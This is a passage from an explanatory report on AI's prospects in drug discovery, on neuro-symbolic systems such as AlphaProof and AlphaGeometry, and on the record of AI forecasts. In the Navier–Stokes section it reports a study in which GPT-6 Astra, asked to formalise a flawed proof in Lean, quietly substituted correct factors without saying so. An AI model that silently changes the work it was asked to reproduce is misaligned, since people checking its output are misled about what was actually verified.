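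| Both | 17.8% | 17.2% |
| Every drug passes Phase I | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| Every drug passes Phase II | 27.2% | 23.9% |

With both improvements, the approval rate more than doubles. But to increase it tenfold, AI would have to get 79 percent of drugs through every stage. The table's figures hold only if an improvement in one phase leaves the success rates in later phases unchanged. If more drugs pass Phase I only because they are safe, many will fail in Phase II because they don't work.

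### The wrong locks

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. According to a column in Mint, AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials bind well to their targets and fail because researchers chose the wrong target. For many diseases, nobody knows which proteins drive the illness or what else changes when a drug blocks one of them.

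Koller's argument explains why Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, has the lowest pass rate. It also explains why AlphaFold has not led to widespread cures, since researchers can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it would help patients. David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, thinks that predicting protein structures covers perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery, according to *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026). Ricks also finds language models "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry and prefers narrow models trained on biological data.

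Better drug design may even draw companies toward the same few targets. Bruce Booth, an investor in computational drug discovery, counts more than 100 drug programs against each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make this crowding worse.

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said a technology executive had told him that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease in seven years, a claim he called "complete BS". According to an article in Mint, he said Vertex had let about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug. Leiden had no obvious reason to want them to fail, since Vertex would have profited from a success. But the result is hard to interpret without knowing what each company tried. If none of the 10,000 compounds could have become a drug, no software would have found one among them.

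The longer history of drug research also gives skeptics reason for doubt. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, the rule that computer chips keep improving exponentially. The decline came even as DNA sequencing, chemical screening and computing became far cheaper. Success rates in trials have fallen too. According to Chancellor, successive studies put the chance that a drug entering Phase I would win approval at 10.4, 9.6, 7.9 and 6.7 percent.

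These figures show that better tools don't automatically produce more drugs. The tools may still have helped, because the task changed too. Companies developed many of the easier drugs first, and new drugs now have to beat them. Companies also work more on cancer, where only 4.7 percent of drugs entering trials succeed, compared with 19.1 percent for blood disorders. Chancellor adds that a success rate may be low partly because companies are willing to attempt hard diseases such as Alzheimer's.

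### Results in patients

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group made the first count of how AI-discovered drugs do in trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), they found that 80 to 90 percent passed Phase I, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 percent, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). About 40 percent passed Phase II, which the team considered comparable to the historical average. The Phase II sample was small, which makes the true rate uncertain. With ten drugs, for instance, four successes would fit a true rate anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent.

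The Phase I result is less impressive than it looks. Chancellor reports that more than 75 percent of all drugs passed Phase I in 2006–2008, but fewer than 40 percent did in 2021–2023. The rate fell because companies now use Phase I to look for signs that a drug works and drop weak ones before paying for larger trials, not because they have become worse at making safe drugs. A young company whose investors are waiting for its only drug has a strong reason to continue, so part of the 80 to 90 percent pass rate may reflect reluctance to drop weak drugs.

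Many more AI-assisted drugs have entered trials since then. An analysis presented at a 2026 cancer conference counted 117 from 63 companies, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty of the drugs had completed Phase I, though a drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it. The FDA has not yet approved a drug from any company founded on AI.

Rentosertib is the best evidence so far that AI can find a new drug target as well as a molecule that acts on it. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a Phase II trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly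 tested safety. In the three groups taking the drug, 72 to 83 percent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent in the placebo group.

The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out. On average, this rose by 98 milliliters in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in the 17 on the placebo. The plausible ranges, 11 to 186 for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo, overlap, so the benefit could be much smaller than it appears. The result is promising, but a larger and longer trial could easily overturn it. According to IntuitionLabs, the trial's report includes a warning that AI-discovered drugs have failed in Phase II about as often as others.

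Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software from Schrödinger that combines machine learning with simulations of how molecules interact, and the drug company Takeda then bought the drug. Schrödinger's chief executive says in the Mint column that nobody heard about it "because we weren't calling it AI". In December 2025 Takeda reported success in two randomized, placebo-controlled Phase III trials. After 16 weeks, more than half of the patients taking the pill had improved by at least 90 percent on a standard scale, and about 30 percent had completely clear skin. The FDA had not announced a decision by late November 2026, when the column appeared.

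Koller's distinction applies to zasocitinib. Drug companies already knew that its target, a protein called TYK2, was worth blocking, because the FDA had approved another company's TYK2 drug for psoriasis in 2022. The software helped to design a better drug for a known target. That can benefit patients greatly, but it would not cure a disease for which nobody has found a target.

Isomorphic Labs has no results from human trials yet. Hassabis first said its drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November 2026, it was still moving its first drugs "towards clinical trials".

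Optimists hope to solve the problem of choosing targets with virtual cells, which are models that predict how a cell will respond to switching off a gene or adding a drug. Researchers could then test thousands of targets in software before making a drug. If this raised success to 85 percent in Phase I, 80 percent in Phase II and 84 percent in Phase III, about 52 percent of drugs would win approval, more than six times the rate in 2011–2020. But a virtual cell has to be trained on experiments that change one thing and measure the result, and these are expensive. A model of a single cell also can't predict whether a patient's memory will improve.

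### Javorsky's case against waiting for superintelligence

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies the risks and benefits of AI. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that missing data, the slow pace of disease, bad incentives and outdated regulation hold medicine back, rather than a shortage of intelligence. She thinks a superintelligent system would run into all of these obstacles. Her father died of esophageal cancer, and when she looked up its five-year survival rate 14 years after first seeing it, it had risen only from 20 to 21.9 percent.

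Her historical argument is that medical knowledge has already grown explosively without a matching rise in cures. By some estimates, it took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020. But these estimates can't be measuring anything close to understanding, because doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold in a year, and nobody thinks doctors understood disease 32 times better in 2021 than in 2020. The growth in published papers is a poor guide to what a capable virtual biologist would achieve.

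Javorsky also describes cancer mortality as largely flat, whereas Amodei says it is falling by 2 percent a year. Both descriptions can be fair. The risk of dying of cancer at any given age has fallen, but the American population is growing and aging, so the number of deaths each year has stayed near 600,000.

Her argument about data is stronger. Chess has complete rules, but nobody can calculate from first principles what a drug will do in a human body, so researchers have to measure it. The existing measurements are poor, since hospitals designed their electronic records for billing and up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, according to Javorsky. A model trained on this material will learn its errors too. In AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she adds that AI cannot analyze patient data that nobody collected. Amodei would answer that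 his virtual biologist would collect them. But the most useful data come from patients, and collecting them takes consent, money and often years.

Of the obstacles to curing diseases, incentives seem the hardest for intelligence to fix. Researchers used AI to discover the antibiotic halicin in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant, so the makers sell little. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, repeats Javorsky's example of the cancer drug tanespimycin. It was hard to make, and its patent had too little time left to repay the cost of further trials.

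Regulation can also hide a drug's value. Javorsky points out that a drug may work remarkably well in 30 percent of patients and still fail a trial that measures the average effect. That average is less than a third of the effect in responders. Because the number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect, this trial would need about 11 times as many patients as one that enrolled only responders. An AI model that could identify responders in advance would make the trial much smaller and save a good drug from rejection.

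Marcus agrees with most of the essay but thinks it understates how far today's algorithms fall short. He believes beating cancer will take both reform and deeper forms of AI that can reason about chemistry and biology.

Javorsky praises medical AI models trained on large, carefully labeled datasets to read mammograms or predict whether a compound will be toxic. Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey is less satisfied with the toxicity models. He traces about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of drug development to safety problems, often because a drug acts on something other than its target, and finds that current AI struggles to predict this.

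Javorsky and Amodei want many of the same things, including better measurements, better substitutes for animal tests and shorter trials. Amodei expects powerful AI to do much of the work needed to achieve them, whereas Javorsky thinks people have to reform the system first, and that money spent on superintelligence would do more good if it went to that reform.

### Could a clinical trial take one year?

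Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a large trial to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Regulators approve treatments faster when they work very well. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a good drug to take about a year from start to finish.

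In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of the trial. Her example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 percent of osteoporosis drugs pass Phase III. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Such a trial has to wait until enough people break a bone, so it needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

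Suppose 3 percent of untreated patients would break a bone during a trial. If a drug prevents a third of these fractures, researchers need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. If it prevents nine-tenths of them, a few hundred in each group are enough. A better drug therefore makes the trial much smaller and cheaper, as Amodei says. But researchers still have to wait for untreated patients to break bones, which takes about as long in a small trial as in a large one.

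Safety also sets a minimum trial size. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The COVID-19 vaccine trials are a poor guide to trial length because, as Javorsky notes, COVID-19 runs its course in two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades.

The most promising way to shorten trials is to use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes early and reliably predicts the outcome. Bone density can serve as one for fractures. Getting it through the qualification process took 12 years, according to Teslo, because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory path was long and unclear. AI could have helped with the analysis but not with those obstacles.

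Surrogates also affect where research money goes. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found the FDA relied on short-term measures in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money.

Reform could save time in early trials too. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most of them and the company only has to notify the regulator, whereas in the United States the FDA reviews them as well. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and calls the FDA the main bottleneck. He was responding to Matthew Zirwas, a doctor who now expects AI to cure diseases sooner than he used to, because he thinks each innovation will make the next one easier. Faster approval would help in either case, but even in a country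 with no regulator, a trial that measures fractures would have to wait for them to happen.

### The 2036 deadline

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, told the *Financial Times* that within a decade AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight. The column in Mint reports that he also hopes AI will raise the share of drugs that succeed from 8 percent to 12 percent. That would mean 50 percent more approvals if companies tested as many drugs as they do now. George Yancopoulos, the chief scientific officer of Regeneron, doubts that AI will cut development time from 15 years to five.

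*Must AI cure cancer?*, from the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, similarly estimates a saving of 20 to 25 percent, or about three years. Half of that would come from faster discovery, and much of the rest from recruiting patients and analyzing data more quickly. The newsletter presents this as good news, because hundreds of drugs enter development each year and small improvements in each one's odds add up.

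Amodei's deadline is much more demanding. If a drug takes 12 years to develop, work on it had to start by November 2024 for it to be ready in November 2036. If it takes eight, researchers have until November 2028 to choose the target, and they have time for only one attempt. If it takes one year, as Amodei expects, they have until 2035 and time for several failed attempts before then. His forecast therefore depends at least as much on shorter trials as on smarter models.

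Curing most diseases by 2036 looks unlikely on this evidence, even if models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026. The best prospects are diseases with a known cause and an outcome that doctors can measure within months, such as many infections, some blood cancers and some single-gene disorders. Hepatitis C was one such disease. Alzheimer's is nearly the opposite, because its cause is still uncertain and a prevention trial would have to follow healthy people for years.

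Phase II trials should provide the first real test of the larger claim. Drugs designed with the help of 2026 models, against targets those models helped choose, could begin to produce Phase II results around 2030. If 70 or 80 percent of them worked, most drug-company executives would have been much too cautious. A rate near 30 percent would mean that AI had helped design many new molecules, but that most were still aimed at the wrong targets.

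## How do hybrid systems work, and do the recent proofs count in their favour?

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need symbolic components to reason reliably, and he thinks recent successes in mathematics support his view. His opponents reply that a general language model did the inventive work in the 2026 proofs and that the proof checker only confirmed it. The dispute is hard to judge because people apply the word "hybrid" to very different systems. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) lists AlphaGo as a hybrid because its conventional search program calls neural networks to evaluate Go moves.

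### A network that suggests and an engine that deduces

Proofs in geometry often need a point or line that is missing from the original diagram. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, starts with a symbolic engine that applies rules of geometry to the known facts until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, a language model adds something to the diagram, here the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can finish the proof. On harder problems, the engine and the language model alternate several times.

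Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the language model without human proofs, as they describe in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Sometimes a proof needed a point that the conclusion did not mention, and the model learned from these cases which points are worth adding. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used an added point.

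They then tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with people's rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |

A comparison like this is the best evidence about a hybrid because it shows how much each part contributes. The engine solved almost half the problems alone and also produced the training data. Adding the trained network solved 11 more problems, while adding expert-written rules solved only four more. GPT-4 contributed almost nothing, but it dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to what a current model would contribute.

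### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

In AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, the network proposes every step of the proof and Lean checks it. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. The network receives the facts established so far and the goals that remain, written in Lean. The goal might be to prove that for every whole number n there is a larger prime.
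2. The network, which has 3 billion parameters, proposes several next steps, called tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. One tactic might define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. If n is 4, then n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5.
3. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or an updated list of facts and goals. It might now remain to prove that p is prime and that p is larger than n.
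4. A search program follows the most promising branches until it has a complete proof or runs out of time.
5. Training makes the network more likely to propose the tactics that worked, and corrects its estimates of how long proofs take.

A proof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score better. If a goal splits into two parts that need four and nine tactics, only the longer part counts, and the proof loses nine points rather than 13. This encourages the network to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

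Before entering the loop, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. To supply practice problems, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslated problem was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting Lean statement.

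The loop also answers an objection from Yann LeCun. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) quotes him as saying that logic is incompatible with the way networks learn because it is discrete. Networks learn by calculating how tiny changes in their parameters would change a result, and this calculation is impossible when a checker only accepts or rejects. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it only requires knowing which attempts succeeded.

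AlphaProof improved steadily with more computing power. On a set of past IMO problems that excluded geometry, it solved 33 percent with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 44 percent with 12 hours. It solved 58 percent when it spent an average of 500 chip-days on each problem, mostly practicing on variants of it. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the one geometry problem, and the combined score was one point short of a gold medal.

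Somebody has to state the problem in Lean before the loop can start, and this step can fail. For the 2024 contest, people did it by hand, which Marcus calls "a kind of cheat". Four of the problems also required finding an answer before proving it, so Gemini supplied hundreds of guesses and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. If the search never solves a problem, the system has no successful steps to learn from. AlphaProof solved only 20 percent of past problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, compared with 76 percent in number theory. Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems use a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to invent new ones.

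A specialized hybrid led only until the next IMO, in July 2025, when general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean.

### Language models that call a solver

A language model can also hand part of a problem to a calculator, a program it has just written or a logic solver. One such system, LINC, uses a language model to translate statements into formal logic and a solver to work out what follows. In the syllogism test described earlier, GPT-5 sometimes gave a wrong explanation for a right answer. A solver would not make that mistake, but it relies on the model's translation. If the model translates "only members can vote" as "all members can vote", the solver will give a valid proof that some member can vote when she can't.

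Wan, Liu and colleagues report in *REASON* (2026) that hybrids of this general kind beat plain language models of similar size on reasoning, mathematics and question answering, and sometimes match much larger ones. They have an interest in the result because they are designing a chip for hybrids. Such a chip might help because ordinary graphics chips are good at multiplying large matrices but bad at following branching logic. In their measurements on a graphics chip, the symbolic part of AlphaGeometry took 64 percent of the running time but did 19 percent of the arithmetic.

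### A robot with a planner

Robots can use a neural network to see and a symbolic planner to decide what to do. The planner has a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes, and searches for a sequence that leads to the goal. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that handles images and text records the few facts that matter for a household task, and a planner uses them to choose the actions. The system completed 94.5 to 99.5 percent of tasks in one simulated environment and 90.3 to 97.8 percent in another.

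The comparison that Marcus cites most approvingly comes from Tufts University. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of disks. They compared a hybrid with π0, an open model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. One version of π0 received only the instruction to play the game, while another received a correct plan, one step at a time.

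| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block game | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block game, absent from training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy used in training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a complete game. People labeled the stages of each demonstration, and software inferred the rules from them. π0 was trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games, and its training used about 80 times as much energy. Matthias Scheutz, one of the researchers, explains in Tufts' *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* that rules reduce the trial and error a system needs to learn.

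The gap between 95 and 34 percent may have little to do with planning, though. A three-block game takes seven moves. A robot that completes 87 percent of single moves would complete seven in a row about 38 percent of the time, and one that completes 99 percent would do so 93 percent of the time. Those figures are close to the actual results. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements, and the version with a correct plan did worst. Part of π0's poor performance may have come from its standard training script, which applied a conversion that this data did not need, although removing the conversion did not change the overall pattern.

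The four-block game is better evidence for the hybrid. It takes 15 moves, so by the same arithmetic π0 alone should have won about 12 percent of the time, but it never won. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the opening of the three-block game, even when the plan was to put the first block somewhere else. Marcus describes this failure, in which a network has learned a particular sequence instead of a rule.

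This is weak evidence about the largest models. π0 has a few billion parameters, and a better model did far better on the planning task. When Duggan and colleagues showed language models pictures of the game and asked for a plan, two small open models failed every time, while GPT-5 gave the shortest plan in 84 percent of cases and an invalid one in the rest. A conventional planner with the right rules would have made no mistakes, but GPT-5 could also have written such a planner.

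More training can also help a plain model with long tasks. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised one model's success on a set of long simulated tasks from 17.3 to 97.6 percent, with no symbolic planner. In a pilot on the same set, the hybrid in *NS-VLA* (2026) completed 57.9 percent after the first step, compared with 25.0 and 40.9 percent for plain models. These experiments differ too much to rank the systems, but they suggest that such a lead depends heavily on how each system was trained.

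Marcus accepts part of this, writing in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the Tufts system is purpose-built and that hybrids are "not a panacea". He would like a general system that can choose the symbolic tools each task needs. A language model that writes and runs its own code is arguably the closest so far, and both sides cite it as support for their view.

### Who gets the credit?

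Marcus argues that neural networks learn well but generalize badly, while symbolic systems generalize well but learn badly. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he lists three things he thinks AI has to take from the symbolic tradition. The first is operations on variables, as in the equation y = 3x + 2, which works for any x, including values nobody has tried. The second is structure, so that "horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" have different meanings. The third is database-like records that keep individuals separate from the kinds they belong to. He warned in 2001 that a network without such records would overgeneralize and state falsehoods about individuals.

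He regards AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as hybrids that succeeded where pure networks had failed, and says that OpenAI and xAI accidentally proved him right in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that adding symbols to neural networks is like attaching gas engines to electric ones. AlphaProof is a good counterexample, because Lean gave its network a reliable way to learn from its own attempts.

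The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is the opponents' best example, because it came from a general-purpose model. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician later got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result, although knowing that the conjecture was false may have made this much easier. Marcus's own *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* contains the most useful comment for the opponents. It quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks the real technical news was that a model reasoning in text had managed without the elaborate software that earlier systems needed.

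Opponents also complain that Marcus's camp calls almost any program symbolic. Shreyas Srinivas, replying to Gadgil (2026) in *Discussion*, a thread on a forum for Lean users, called a language model's use of Python "explicitly symbolic" and counted the version-control program git among the products of classical AI. He had a serious point, because in one joint project he found recent AI "next to useless" while classical theorem provers did very well. But every neural network runs on ordinary software. If all software counts as symbolic, every AI system is a hybrid, and no result could count against the claim that AI needs hybrids.

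A more useful test is to remove the symbolic part and measure how much worse the system performs, as Trinh and colleagues did with AlphaGeometry. A 2026 model could be run on the same open problems with Lean and code, with code only, and with neither. If it solved nearly as many with neither, Marcus would be wrong about mathematics. If it solved hardly any, his opponents would have to admit that the general network did not solve the problems alone.

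Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, says the proof depended on an exceptional mathematician, Lean, and Lean's library of more than two million lines of mathematics. He concludes that the success may not carry over to medicine or business, where formal checking is hard. That seems right, but it also limits his own remedy, hybrid systems. If hybrids do best where somebody can state exact rules, adding a symbolic engine to a language model will not help much with a disease whose causes nobody knows.

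### What did the checker do in each proof?

A checker can do three jobs. In training, it can reward the network for correct work. During the search for a proof, it can reject bad steps, so that the model tries something else. Once the model has an answer, the checker can confirm it. If the checker only confirms the answer, it makes us more confident in the proof but did not help to find it.

| Result | In training | During the search | After the answer |
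|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean | Lean, at every step | Lean |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | Unknown | Apparently none; the model reasoned in text | Mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Unknown | Agents could run code; any use of Lean is unclear | Lean |
| OpenAI's 372 problems, October | Unknown | Unknown | Checker code for 127 problems |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Unknown | Unclear | Lean |

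For Navier–Stokes, the order of events supports the opponents' view. According to OpenAI, the agents had what they considered a proof before GPT-6 Astra, a different model, produced the Lean version. The agents could still have tested parts of the proof in Lean while working on it.

Less information is available about the October results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI did not disclose the model's architecture or training, or whether Lean checked the proofs only at the end or repeatedly during the process. He grants that the system could be a real step toward AGI, but says it could equally be a clever use of Lean that works only in mathematics. His complaint is fair, but without that information, nobody, including supporters of hybrids like Marcus, can count these proofs as evidence for hybrid systems.

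Whether checkers used in training make a system hybrid may be the hardest question to settle. The program that checks a model's practice answers may only compare a number with an answer key. Marcus could call this symbolic, but it is far from the rules and structured representations he says AI needs, and the network still has to find the reasoning.

On the public evidence, the 2026 proofs are a success for pairing a strong language model with a checker. They are weak evidence that a model needs symbolic machinery to produce the idea for a proof, and the unit distance result is evidence that it sometimes doesn't.

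### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

Even when Lean confirms a theorem, it may not have checked the proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, which is a valid proof of the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

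The usual procedure for formalising a proof allows the Lean version to differ from the written one. A model receives a theorem in Lean and a proof in ordinary language, then revises its Lean version of the proof until the checker accepts it. Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument has a mistake, the model has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

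Bastounis and colleagues found two clear mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof. In one, the Lean code proves a slightly weaker statement about an auxiliary equation. To control the derivatives of the equation's solution up to order m, the code uses m + 5 derivatives of the input, while the paper uses m + 4. Both arguments add up terms over a two-dimensional grid, and the terms shrink as a power of the distance from its center. The power is 3 in the paper and 4 in the Lean code, because each extra derivative raises it by one. Either is enough, since the sum is finite for any power above 2.

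The other, deeper mismatch is in the step that bounds the effect of pressure far from the center of the flow. The paper relies on a published theorem, while the Lean code divides the expression differently and uses a simpler fact. The two bounds contain different quantities and are hard to compare.

The paper still needs the same review as any other, because Lean checked a different argument. Neither mismatch means that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. The mismatches also make it harder to divide credit between the agents and Lean. If the written proof is correct, the agents produced it without Lean checking that version. If it contains errors that the Lean version repaired, Lean contributed more to the solution than OpenAI's timetable suggests.

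Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page paper is technically correct, though Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority because he has not followed the arguments himself. Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said at a Royal Society meeting in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

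Translating the Lean proof back into English would not fully solve the problem, because somebody would have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Their result rules out a single method that works for every mathematical text. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as the three of them did here, though they found the work delicate and very slow.

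## How accurate have past forecasts of AI been?

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. Optimists have often expected products that must work on streets and in hospitals to arrive sooner than they did. In the 2020s, most forecasters, including experts, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming.

### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast names an event, a date and a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that an AI system will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. "AI will transform science" gives no date or probability, and people could disagree about whether it had happened. Few older forecasts are as clear as the first example. Open Philanthropy's 2019 review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found that long-range forecasts were often too vague to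 judge, seldom came with probabilities, and in most cases had no simple baseline for comparison.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores:

- if the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

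Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster who believes 70 percent and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100 percent would worsen the expected score to 0.30. A single score is weak evidence of skill, though, because events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten.

### Published predictions since 1950

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The dates often differed by fifty years. Twenty-one of the 62 predictions they labeled as expert put such an AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. They also found little support for the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own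 lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The paper's most striking conclusion was that experts predict no differently from anyone else, and it rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the column they seem to have read as "expert" recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

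| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who work on AGI are clearly more optimistic than other AI researchers. They may know more about it, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

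The collection also draws heavily on a few sources. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 forecasts and traced 46 of them to three sources: five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three dated from 1971 to 1992. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the forecasts, and this applies to the famous "always twenty years away" pattern too.

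### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of this problem because the organizers choose whom to ask. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. It followed similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of each event.

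| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines could take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then 13 years earlier in the single year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so it was never a precise forecast. Researchers don't always move their dates earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when some of the 2016 respondents were asked again in 2019, their combined date went from 2062 to 2076, although the group was so small that this may be chance.

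The gap between the table's two columns is stranger, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet respondents expected machines to be able to do every job about 70 years after they could do every task. Grace and colleagues cannot explain this. People asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder.

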